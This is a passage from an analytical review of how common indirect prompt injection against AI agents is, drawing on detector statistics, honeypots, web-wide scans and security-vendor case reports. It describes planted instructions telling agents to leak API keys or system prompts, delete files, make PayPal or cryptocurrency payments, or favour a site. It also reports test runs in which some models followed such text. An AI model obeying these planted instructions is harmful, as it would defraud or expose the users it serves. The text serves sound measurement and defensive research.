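However, an attack's length is weak evidence of how it arrived, because people also type or paste long attacks directly. For example, Elzer and colleagues recorded several hundred words of role-play instructions that someone sent directly to their decoy server rather than through a web page. Check Point could have tested its interpretation by separating text that users entered from text that tools returned, if its product records the difference.

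Check Point writes that as agents became more common, prompts came to include large blocks of web pages, documents and tool output. Its point is that this gave attackers more places to hide instructions. But it meant more harmless text that detectors could mistakenly flag, so false alarms could also explain the trend.

The same report repeats the finding about system prompts, credits it to Check Point's own AI security researchers, and links to Lakera's article. Because both refer to the same study, the report doesn't independently confirm the finding.

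### How false alarms affect the flagged share

A detector misses some attacks and flags some harmless text. Let *a* be the share of prompts that contain an attack, *r* the share of those attacks that the detector catches (its recall), and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). Then:

flagged share = a·r + (1 − a)·f

A vendor's total count of detections includes both real attacks and false alarms. If the vendor publishes only that total, readers can't tell how much of it comes from each.

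Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.5%. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. In total it flags 0.59% of prompts, and only about 15% of those contain an attack.

In this example, doubling the number of attacks would raise the flagged share only to 0.68%, while doubling the false-alarm rate, with no extra attacks, would raise it to 1.09%. Retraining the detector or lowering its threshold could cause such a change. Gavish describes how Google can release quick fixes for a new attack, such as a rule that matches particular text, without waiting to retrain a model. Any vendor that releases such a fix between March and May is comparing results from two different detectors.

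According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% on production traffic for the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode. The classifier looks for dangerous actions the user didn't want, whatever caused them, so these rates aren't specific to attacks. But they are close to those in the illustration, and if one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about 17% of the classifier's alarms would be real. The same paper tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly because some file edits bypassed it. The miss rate on one mix of cases may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

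Long prompts make false alarms more likely if a detector splits them into blocks and flags the whole prompt when any block looks suspicious. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each harmless block has a 0.02% chance of causing a false alarm and that errors are independent. A harmless prompt with *n* blocks then has a 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ chance of being flagged, which is about 0.2% for 10 blocks and 1% for 50.

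If the typical prompt grew from 10 blocks to 50, false alarms alone would raise detections fivefold, to 1%. Detections in short prompts would stay flat, as they did in Check Point's data. This example was designed to reproduce the reported pattern, so the match doesn't show that Check Point's rise consists of false alarms. A fivefold increase in length within two months would be large for a whole customer base, although it could happen if a few big customers switched from chatbots to agents. Errors in neighbouring blocks of a document also tend to occur together, which would make the increase in detections smaller.

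False alarms could also hide part of a real increase. If the false-alarm rate *f* stayed at 0.1% and the detection rate *r* at 90%, a fivefold rise in the flagged share, from 0.2% to 1%, would mean that attacks had risen about ninefold, from about 0.11% to 1% of prompts.

Check Point could narrow down the cause by having people examine a random sample of flags from each month and by running May's detector on March's prompts. The second check requires Check Point to have kept those prompts, which customers may not allow. Without either check, the series shows only that Check Point's detector flagged long text more often in May. An increase in indirect attacks could explain that, as could an increase in the amount of text.

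### What model and product providers disclose

A company that runs an agent can see more than a guardrail vendor can. It may have the incoming page, the model's response and the tool call that followed, and could use them to estimate how often agents obey planted instructions. But when providers publish information about their monitoring, they mostly describe how it works.

Google draws on four sources for its catalogue of indirect injection attacks against Workspace, its suite of email and office software. Staff attack the products by hand, automated systems generate and refine attacks, outside researchers report flaws for rewards, and Google collects attacks that others have made public. Employees reproduce each attack, remove duplicates and record its technique and impact. They then generate variants and run them against applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence.

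Google's test attacks are a good way to measure a defence, because Google knows which inputs are attacks. They can't be used to measure how often real attackers target Workspace, because Google decides how many tests to run. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figure for the reduction or for the number of attempted attacks on users.

OpenAI has automated monitors that identify and block prompt injections. They can also detect people using its platform to develop and test injections before release, activity that a guardrail in someone else's application would never record. These records could give early warning of new methods. They would also include a lot of legitimate testing by security researchers and developers, so anyone using them to count attackers would need to separate the two groups.

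OpenAI also searches for exploits against its own browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attackers that the company trains by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for attacks that work) to find flaws before criminals use them. An exploit found this way shows that an attack is possible, but if OpenAI fixes the flaw in time, its records may never contain a real attempt.

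### GreyNoise's 91,000 sessions

Honeypots avoid many false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. But their logs also record visits from research projects that scan the whole internet, so a visit isn't necessarily an attack.

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on your own computer. It doesn't require a password by default, so anyone can use the model if the owner connects it to the internet without restricting access.

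Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days starting on 28 December. The sender queried more than 70 model endpoints (interfaces through which software can query a model) with harmless messages such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thinks the sender was checking which model answered, as part of a search for badly configured servers that would give access to commercial models at the owner's expense. It attributes the campaign to a professional because both addresses had long been used to exploit software flaws.

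GreyNoise describes one other campaign, which tried to make the servers contact an outside address. This is a common test for a flaw called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. The campaign used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries but nearly identical software. GreyNoise concluded that the senders were probably security researchers or people hunting for bug rewards, though perhaps less careful than they should have been.

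Neither campaign attacked an agent. The decoys offered a model to query, but had no user's task to hijack and no email account or payment service to misuse. Check Point Research classes the 91,000 sessions as ordinary attacks on infrastructure, which it says "don't need a model to misbehave". The sessions are evidence that people look for exposed model servers on a large scale, although most of the sessions came from two addresses.

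Later honeypots had similar traffic. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days from June to September 2026 and logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or software version. Simple arithmetic was by far the most common type of prompt, probably because it is an easy way to check that a model works.

Their experiment also shows that a honeypot's design can change the number of "attacks" recorded, even when the number of visitors is about the same. Two of the servers gave fixed replies, and two remembered earlier requests and answered simple questions correctly. Each pair attracted about 1,800 addresses, but the fixed-reply servers received 203,303 requests, more than twice the 87,584 received by the more realistic ones. Elzer and colleagues link the difference to automated programs that kept retrying.

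### Attacks on servers and attacks on agents

Some honeypots imitate software closer to agents, including MCP servers. GreyNoise set up several in an earlier experiment, some open, some requiring a key and some with a key deliberately left exposed. Scanners found all of them within days, but no one sent an attack specific to MCP.

By July 2026, scanners were looking for MCP servers. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from an ordinary web server that ran no AI software. Visitors from 49 addresses had sent a correctly formed MCP greeting and waited for a reply. Others had requested the files where coding assistants store their settings and passwords. Requests related to AI agents totaled only about 200, far fewer than the routine probes for older software.

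Other decoys recorded actual attempts to break in, many through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to model providers and holds the keys to their services. Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys, almost 3,000 of which tried to make LiteLLM send those keys to an attacker. Some intruders used the decoys as free computing power for their own agents, so agents appear in Zenity's logs as the intruders' tools rather than as victims.

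LiteLLM can test an MCP server by starting it, and on a vulnerable system an attacker can use this feature to start any program. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports 601 such requests from three addresses. Each carried a program that would collect passwords and cloud keys and return them inside the description of a fake tool. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports the same method on separate honeypots, where the program installed a cryptocurrency miner. Since two unconnected groups saw it, there is little doubt that attackers use this method. However, it is a conventional exploit, because the server runs the program without involving a model.

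Elzer and colleagues recorded prompts aimed at models, including attempts to extract system prompts and earlier conversations. One visitor tried to create a model whose built-in template would add an instruction to send user data to an outside address, which could have affected anyone who used that model later. Other visitors sent requests listing tools for reading and writing files, which Elzer and colleagues count as tool-abuse attacks. But in Ollama's interface, the caller supplies and runs the tools, so these visitors may only have been checking whether a free model could power their own agent.

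Wiz, a cloud security company, makes the strongest claim about agents. On decoys running agent frameworks such as LangChain and Flowise, it saw commands that made the server contact an address the attacker controlled. Wiz believes attackers had sent prompts telling the agent to run a command with its shell tool, then waited for the contact to confirm that the command had run. It calls this "blind prompt injection" because the attacker doesn't need to see the agent's answer. Attackers who got in then installed cryptocurrency miners.

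If Wiz is right, these attacks got the model to comply. But Wiz inferred the prompts from the programs that the server started rather than capturing them, and it reconstructed the example prompt in its report from public attack guides. An intruder who exploited an ordinary bug to run the same command could leave the same trace, and Wiz saw attackers exploit such bugs on its other decoys. A log of the text that reached the model would settle the question.

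Hammouchi and Lenzini built their decoy partly to capture whole sessions of tool calls, but it recorded none in eight weeks. The decoy could also recognise fake credentials planted as bait, but no visitor presented one, and they note that this can happen only once such credentials are circulating where thieves can find them. They call the absence "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world", because they ran one server for a short time, 71% of its visitors sent a single request and left, and a skilled attacker could have noticed that its replies came from a fixed list.

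Elzer and colleagues also saw no indirect injection, but their servers could hardly have recorded any, because a server honeypot only records attackers who contact it. In indirect injection, the attacker can plant an instruction in a web page and wait for an agent to visit. To catch the kettle seller's hidden sentence, a decoy would have to be an agent that reads web pages as part of a task.

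## Scans of the public web for planted instructions

Researchers can also search web pages for planted instructions instead of waiting for an attacker to contact a decoy. These scans provide evidence only of attempted attacks, but they let researchers calculate what fraction of the pages contain a payload. Vendors' detection figures often lack the total needed to calculate a comparable rate.

In April 2026, Khodayari et al. and Google both published scans of the public web for planted instructions. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages.

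### From 1.2 billion addresses to 15,387 injections

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They built a search list of 3,963 phrases by collecting wording from research papers, company reports and published demonstrations, then swapping in synonyms for the main words. They considered machine-learning detectors, which might have caught less familiar wording, but these were too slow for so many pages.

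The search found 27,860 matches. Another 3,346 came from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, which also cover servers that no web page links to.

Two reviewers then checked the matches, counting text that worked as an instruction to a machine and excluding pages that only quoted or discussed one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information sent with a page), because such a phrase is very unlikely to be there unless it is meant as an instruction. They grouped the remaining matches by wording and position, read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches looked like, and gave similar matches the same label. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then went through anything still unclear one by one.

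| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

(The hosts add up to more than 2,042 because some appear in more than one source.)

More than half of the Common Crawl matches were false positives, compared with about 1% of the other matches. Part of this gap exists because the reviewers automatically accepted matches in headers, which made up about three quarters of the injections from Censys and Shodan.

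### Eight pages in a million

Only the Common Crawl row gives an estimate of how common injections are. The researchers asked Censys and Shodan for matching pages, so those rows have no total to divide by. For Common Crawl, the calculation is:

9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion URLs ≈ 8 per million

That is about one page in 124,000. By host, the rate is 285 out of 24.8 million, or one in 87,000. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives a higher figure for the web, about 13 per million, but it divides the injections from all three sources by the Common Crawl total alone.

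Eight per million is a lower bound, because the search could find only phrases on its list. An agent's chance of meeting a payload on the next page it opens also differs from this rate, because agents don't pick pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond rank 100,000. Some kinds of site, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. An agent that reads the news on large sites would probably meet fewer than eight per million, and one that works through job advertisements would probably meet more.

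A few site owners can also change the page rate substantially. Two hosts supplied 1,463 pages containing instructions for the reader to tell a story about some topic. If their owners deleted that text, the rate would fall by more than a tenth.

The combined collection is even more lopsided when counted by host. One header field, X-LLM, appears on 1,017 of the 2,042 hosts. One template, an order to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018. The counts are so close that the template is probably the text in the X-LLM header, perhaps installed on about half the hosts by a single operator or piece of software.

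### Who plants the text and where they put it

Khodayari and colleagues attribute 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data to the operators of the sites where they appear. Another 18% are in material that outsiders publish on a platform, such as job advertisements on a listings site. The remaining 220 injections, or 2%, are in comments and other posts by visitors.

Many of the injections share wording. The researchers removed variable details such as numbers, then grouped injections that had most of their words in common, which produced 363 templates. Of these, 54 cover 95% of cases, while 144 appear only once. Besides the request for random numbers, common templates include instructions to stop with an error, write an editorial, or send the user to a different website. People seem to copy these texts from one another. A filter that recognised the 54 templates would catch nearly everything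 this scan found, but it might do much less well against injections the scan missed.

About half of the injections, 7,887, are in HTTP headers, mostly in a nonstandard field called X-AI. Another 2,892 are in code comments, page metadata, or structured data meant for search engines. Together these make up the 70% of injections that browsers don't display.

The other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, where a visitor could in principle see them. In January 2026 the researchers opened these pages in an automated browser and found 2,703 concealed injections, about 92% of those that remained, and 236 visible ones. The rest were gone or were on pages that wouldn't load. The concealed injections most often had low contrast with the background, were covered by another element, or sat outside the visible part of the page. The researchers counted text as concealed if its contrast ratio was below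 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of it may have been faint but legible.

Hiding an instruction from human readers is weak evidence of bad intent, because a site owner who wants to tell crawlers to leave has no reason to show people the message.

### What the site owners want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into six objectives.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
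|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse this person's details |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Include a phrase that gives the AI away |
| Generic override | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something else, for no clear purpose |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product, or treat this page as the authority |
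| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt, or send out secret keys |

The second column adds up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several labels. For example, one site's text fits both disruption and data protection because it contains a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property.

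Instructions meant to protect data are mainly copyright notices and requests to leave personal information alone. The requests appear on 1,501 hosts. The copyright notices are nearly as numerous but appear on only 357 hosts, which suggests that larger publishers post many of them.

Some planted instructions are meant to identify bots. In 2,499 cases, the text is an instruction for any AI to include a telltale phrase in its response. An employer can put this in a job advertisement and then look for the phrase in applications. Site owners also use it in forums, sign-up forms and support chats. Another 598 cases, on just 18 hosts, are traps meant to make an agent reveal itself. One instructs the agent to request a particular page and include its model's name and the answer to a sum. A simple crawler would not do the sum, so a correct answer is good evidence that a language model read the page.

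These uses still count as prompt injection. An employer may be justified in wanting to know who wrote an application, but the applicant is still worse off when their agent opens a cover letter by announcing that it is a bot.

Programmers use hidden text in similar ways on GitHub, a site where they store code and discuss changes to it. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments there for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent reading the raw version receives. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text for AI systems. Two thirds were projects' notes to their own agents. Another 345 were defensive and mostly told contributors' agents to identify themselves or to leave part of a form for a human. A few were traps, such as a request that automated agents add robot emojis to a title. Only 43 cases, or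 2%, were attacks on someone else's agent.

The harmful part of the web collection is also small, and some of it is very concentrated. Of the 542 injections meant to get a site cited as a source, all but one use the same template on a single host. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system prompt and four target other secrets. But a criminal may need only a few pages if the right agents visit them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites whose hidden text pushed agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

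### Thirteen models summarise the pages

For the 5,200 summarisation runs described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections at random and used one page for each. They gave every page to each of the 13 models in four forms, and read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Form of the page | Runs that complied | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
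| Plain text, without the HTML code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in 5 of their 800 runs (0.6%) across all four forms.

The researchers think the differences arise because a page's code shows where text is hidden. An instruction's placement inside a comment or an invisible element is a cue that something is odd. In plain text, the same instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

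The failed runs make the researchers' explanation harder to judge. Many HTML pages and raw responses exceeded the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Those runs lowered the compliance rate, but they aren't evidence of resistance because the model never produced a summary. Leaving them out raises compliance to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below 3.9%. But long pages were a particular problem for small models, which were also the most likely to obey, so the completed runs came disproportionately from models that resist. The browser snapshots are better evidence for the explanation because few of those runs failed and compliance was still only 1.1%.

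Some payloads may never have reached the model. Stripping a page to plain text normally removes HTML comments, and the headers would appear only in the raw response. If many of the 100 injections were in comments or headers, models complied with the payloads they read at a higher rate than the table shows.

The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and the small models in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

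These models had no tools and gave one answer, so a model told to delete files could only write about it. Khodayari and colleagues say that full agents might be more or less susceptible, depending on their instructions and safeguards.

Nakibly and Babo came closer to testing agents by giving their 43 GitHub attacks to five models, each acting as the targeted agent, with imitation tools that recorded calls without running them. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of the attacker's instruction in 8 cases (19%), while the other four models never did. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model took any of the attackers' actions.

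The 19% isn't directly comparable with the results for web pages, because these attacks were more targeted. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's files. Each model also gave just one response, so the test couldn't show how an attack would proceed over several steps.

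### How long a payload stays up

Khodayari and colleagues looked up their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained a payload. The share was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at a year. These figures exclude pages with no archived copy, which were mostly new or short-lived. If none of those pages had a payload a year earlier, the one-year figure would be about 59%.

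When the researchers checked in January 2026, about three months after the Common Crawl snapshot, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in page elements (34%) had disappeared. Some were in job advertisements that had expired or forms that had changed. This is evidence against the researchers' conclusion that injections are highly durable.

The look back includes injections in headers, which an owner can set once for a whole site and forget. The January check covers only text in the body of a page, which people edit more often.

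The look back also overstates how long a typical payload lasts, because it starts from payloads that were still online in October 2025. Suppose that every month ten owners each plant a payload that they remove after a month, and one owner plants a payload that stays up for two years. A scan on any given day will find ten short-lived payloads and 24 long-lived ones, so about 71% will be long-lived, although only one in eleven owners planted one.

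Rechecking known attacks later avoids some of this. When Nakibly and Babo returned to the 43 attacks they had found, on 10 November 2026, 34 were still online and intact, many of them months old. Seven others were gone because the account that posted them had deleted its own projects. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Several had closed the bug report containing the attack, but agents can still read closed reports.

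Looking back from the October collection also can't show whether injections are becoming more common. The collection leaves out pages whose owners removed the payload in the summer of 2025, so nobody knows how many pages originally had one. Measuring growth requires running the same scan on several snapshots.

### Google's repeated scan

Google did repeat its scan, running several versions of Common Crawl through the three-stage filter described earlier. Injections in its malicious category (data theft and destructive commands) rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

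Google's post doesn't give the number of injections behind this percentage, but it was probably small. Khodayari and colleagues found system commands and data theft on at most 34 hosts, and eleven more would be a 32% rise. It also isn't clear whether Google counted injections, pages or sites. If it counted pages, one owner who added a destructive command to every page of a large site could have produced the whole increase. Snapshot size also matters, since a crawl of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

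Google's process found more malicious text in February than in November, but the increase could reflect many new attackers or very few.

Google found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published during 2025. Some of the attempts to keep AI agents away were more elaborate. One lured agents to a second page that sends an endless stream of text, apparently to waste their resources.

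Khodayari and colleagues also found mostly crude text. About 99% of their injections order the model to abandon its task, and 43% add language typical of jailbreaks. But both teams began by searching for well-known phrases, many of which are orders to ignore earlier instructions, so their scans would mostly find blunt commands. They would miss a sentence that steers an agent but looks like an ordinary part of the page.

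### What the scans could not see

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it contains little from the large social networks. Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Scans of the public web also miss private documents, where injections may be far more common. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. This may be because a job applicant has a personal stake in one particular AI system's decision, while most site owners are addressing any AI system that reads the page.

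Both teams searched text, so they would have missed instructions inside images, which an agent that works from screenshots can read. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their list may also miss instructions in other languages or in disguised wording. Google's example phrases are also in English.

A longer list of phrases wouldn't necessarily help. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. After they excluded the output of review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained. Of these, 116 were false positives, including everyday English and security reports that quoted an attack. They switched to looking for hidden text, whatever its wording, but this method can't find an injection written in plain view.

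A site can also show agents something that it doesn't show to anyone else, which is called cloaking. The kettle seller could serve the normal page to people and to Common Crawl, and add the planted sentence only for visitors that identify themselves as shopping agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray tested how often this happens. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, sometimes identifying themselves as an ordinary browser and sometimes as an AI agent or crawler. They also fetched each page several times as a browser to learn how much it changed on its own.

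Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Three offered documentation, and the fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a version of its pages with sponsored copy from a bank. The team's search for typical injection phrases found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which showed the same text to browsers. This suggests that scans that fetch only one version of each page miss little, at least on popular sites. However, Chen and colleagues only imitated AI agents, so they could have missed cloaking by sites that check whether a visitor's network address really belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic.

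They also found that about 25% of the sites refused a visitor using the name of Common Crawl's crawler. The real crawler may be refused less often, because many sites block visitors that can't prove their identity. When the researchers used Anthropic's real page-fetching tool to request pages that had refused their imitation of it, they received 77% of them. Still, the archive probably lacks some popular sites entirely.

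The most common way of steering AI systems may be text that site owners publish openly. About 17% of the domains that Chen and colleagues examined publish a file for language models called llms.txt. On about 70 sites, the file includes directions on how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. The researchers asked six models questions about such sites, with and without these directions. Including the directions raised the share of answers that followed the owner's wishes by about seven percentage points, and warning the models to treat the text as untrusted hardly reduced the effect. A phrase search would miss most of these files, because a company can ask to be recommended without telling the model to ignore anything.

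## Attack campaigns found by security companies

Threat hunting starts with a suspicion, unlike a web scan, which counts how many of a fixed set of pages contain a payload. Analysts at a security company search the data its products collect, such as pages and links customers have opened, for signs of a particular kind of attack. They discard false alarms, read the remaining pages, and follow leads such as a payment account or a second website. They then publish the cases they find most interesting.

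Threat hunting can reveal a lot about what an attacker wanted and how they tried to get it. It doesn't show how common attacks are, because security companies seldom publish how many pages they searched and don't choose their cases at random. Most of them also sell products that block these attacks, which gives them a reason to pick alarming cases.

### A scam advertisement with 24 injections

In December 2025 Unit 42 found a web page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. The page also contained hidden text claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The text was meant for an LLM that checks advertisements before a platform shows them. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports 24 attempts on this page to deliver much the same instruction.

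The scammer probably repeated the instruction because they couldn't know how the checker would process the page, and only one copy had to reach the model. They hid and disguised the copies in different ways, and translated one into languages including French, Chinese and Russian. A script added another copy after the page had loaded, which could get it past security tools that inspect only the original code.

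Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for building payloads across its research, and it regards the advertisement as a sign that attackers are becoming more sophisticated. The page is more elaborate than a one-line joke, but someone could assemble such a page from published research without much skill. Its author labelled the techniques in the code, beginning with "Layer 1", as if working through a checklist. The repetition could also backfire, since a simple filter should detect a page that claims approval two dozen times.

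Unlike the kettle seller, who has to wait for an agent to visit, this scammer could send the page to the ad checker by submitting an advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in use, and it describes no test of its own, so the page is evidence only of an attempt.

### The rest of Unit 42's telemetry

The advertisement is unusual among Unit 42's detections because it had more than one injection, while about 76% of the pages had only one. Getting past content moderation was the third most common aim, at 9.5%, after producing irrelevant output and destroying data.

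Plain, visible text was the most common way to deliver an injection (37.8%). Another 19.8% were inside HTML attributes, which hold settings for parts of a page, and 16.9% used styling code that stops the browser from displaying the text. Khodayari and colleagues found a far smaller share of visible injections, perhaps partly because they counted faint text as concealed. The two teams also found their pages in different ways, so neither share is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

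Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the wording tricks as social engineering, but it applied the label very broadly, so the figure may not mean that attackers mostly try to persuade models. All twelve cases that Unit 42 describes in detail have this label, including an instruction on a blog to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Damianakis and Psounis would call that instruction manipulation, because it gives the model no reason to comply.

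Several of the twelve cases involve money. One site posed as a well-known betting company and described itself as the only trustworthy source. Others tried to make an agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate to a site offering 3D models, buy running shoes, or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 reports no purchase or payment by an agent in any of them.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes payloads from live websites. The company's telemetry flagged pages containing any of four phrases. Two were orders to ignore earlier instructions, and two addressed any reader that is a language model.

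| What the text asks an agent to do | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Send a secret API key (a password for software) and keep quiet about a "flag" | Code comment |
| Refuse to answer on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Hidden element |
| Open an administration page for a "security assessment" | Code comment |
| Send users to the website | Tiny, nearly transparent text |
| Credit the site's author, suggest hiring them, and keep inserting the word "cows" | Hidden paragraph in the footer |
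| Delete a folder that may contain backups | Visible text |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Code comment |
| Produce content chosen by whoever wrote the text | Text hidden from human visitors |
| Give a generic refusal | Code comment |
| Donate through a payment link | Page metadata |

Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several have more innocent explanations. The poem about corn is on the personal website of Ben Tasker, a security engineer according to the web-scraping company Firecrawl. The text with the "cows" promotes the owner of the site it is on. The request for a refusal is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is there to reassure anyone who inspects the code, but whoever wrote it could simply have been joking.

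The request for an API key may come from a puzzle. In hacking contests, a "flag" is the secret text that players must find, so the puzzle's creator may have wanted to stop them from using AI to solve it. The administration page is also ambiguous. If it belongs to the same site, the owner has little to gain from sending a stranger's agent there, except to identify the visitor as a bot. Khodayari and colleagues found traps that worked similarly.

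The requests for money and the command to delete files are harder to excuse. Sewani argues that the PayPal text is a weapon ready for use because it gives an exact amount, a link and step-by-step directions. These details would help an agent make the payment, but they don't show that whoever wrote the text expected to receive $5,000, a sum that many spending limits would block.

Sewani also believes the templates shared between sites are evidence of organised tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, as it was for the shared wording in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues. Help Net Security notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

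In the conclusion, Sewani describes each case as ending with an agent carrying out a real action, but the post includes no test of the ten payloads and no record of an agent obeying one. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a separate Forcepoint laboratory experiment in which hidden text hijacked an email summariser that had no guardrail. But Forcepoint wrote that payload itself, so the result doesn't show whether the payloads from the live websites would work.

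### Zscaler's fake software licence

The payment scam that Zscaler reported in July 2026 targeted agents working on a task. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix an error involving a package called requests-secure-v2. The agent searches the web and finds what looks like the package's documentation. The scammers have filled the page with related search terms so that it ranks highly, a practice called SEO poisoning.

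The page's structured data for search engines describes a $3 developer licence as the fix for the error and gives a payment link. A block of text placed off-screen repeats this. The page also has instructions and code for paying about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a specific wallet. Once the money arrives, a script displays a fake licence key.

This injection presents a payment as part of the agent's task, whereas most of those in the web scans tell the model to abandon its task. Chang and colleagues would classify it as on-topic. The small sum may also be deliberate. Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, told SC Media that amounts of $1 to $5 may be low enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

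Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent chose its own tools and had no spending limit. Zscaler tested it with 26 models, and four made the $3 payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spending limit would probably have made little difference, because few limits would stop such a small payment.

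It is less clear that the hidden text caused the payments. The scammers were also targeting programmers, so the page visibly asks visitors to pay for the licence, and a model could have believed the visible page just as a person might. Zscaler does not report testing the page with the hidden instructions removed. Nakibly and Babo did make that check when they tested attacks on GitHub. The four payments therefore show that some models fall for this scam, but not how much the hidden instructions contributed.

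There is also no evidence that anyone's agent paid the scammers outside the test. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so Zscaler thinks they may have used it in earlier attacks. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, and only the payment company and the scammers could see them.

Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linking to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites asked for small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. One of the ten is the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described in March as a separate case, so the operation was at least four months old when Zscaler exposed it. The PayPal page also appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, so adding up the companies' cases would count both it and the running-shoe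 site twice.

### A fake DeBank site

The second campaign Zscaler found used a website imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and didn't ask agents to pay. Search terms on the site helped it rank in searches for the real one, and hidden text described it as the authoritative address and gave it an invented trust score of 9.9 out of 10. An agent that relied on this text might send its user to the fake site or save the false claim for later use.

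Zscaler gave 26 models the page's content and asked them which DeBank addresses to trust. None accepted the fake site when they also had the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

These results depend heavily on the setup. An agent that can search for the real site can check whether a page is genuine, while a model that receives only one page must rely on what the page claims. Zscaler again doesn't describe a comparison without the hidden text, which matters because a convincing copy of a website can fool a reader without it.

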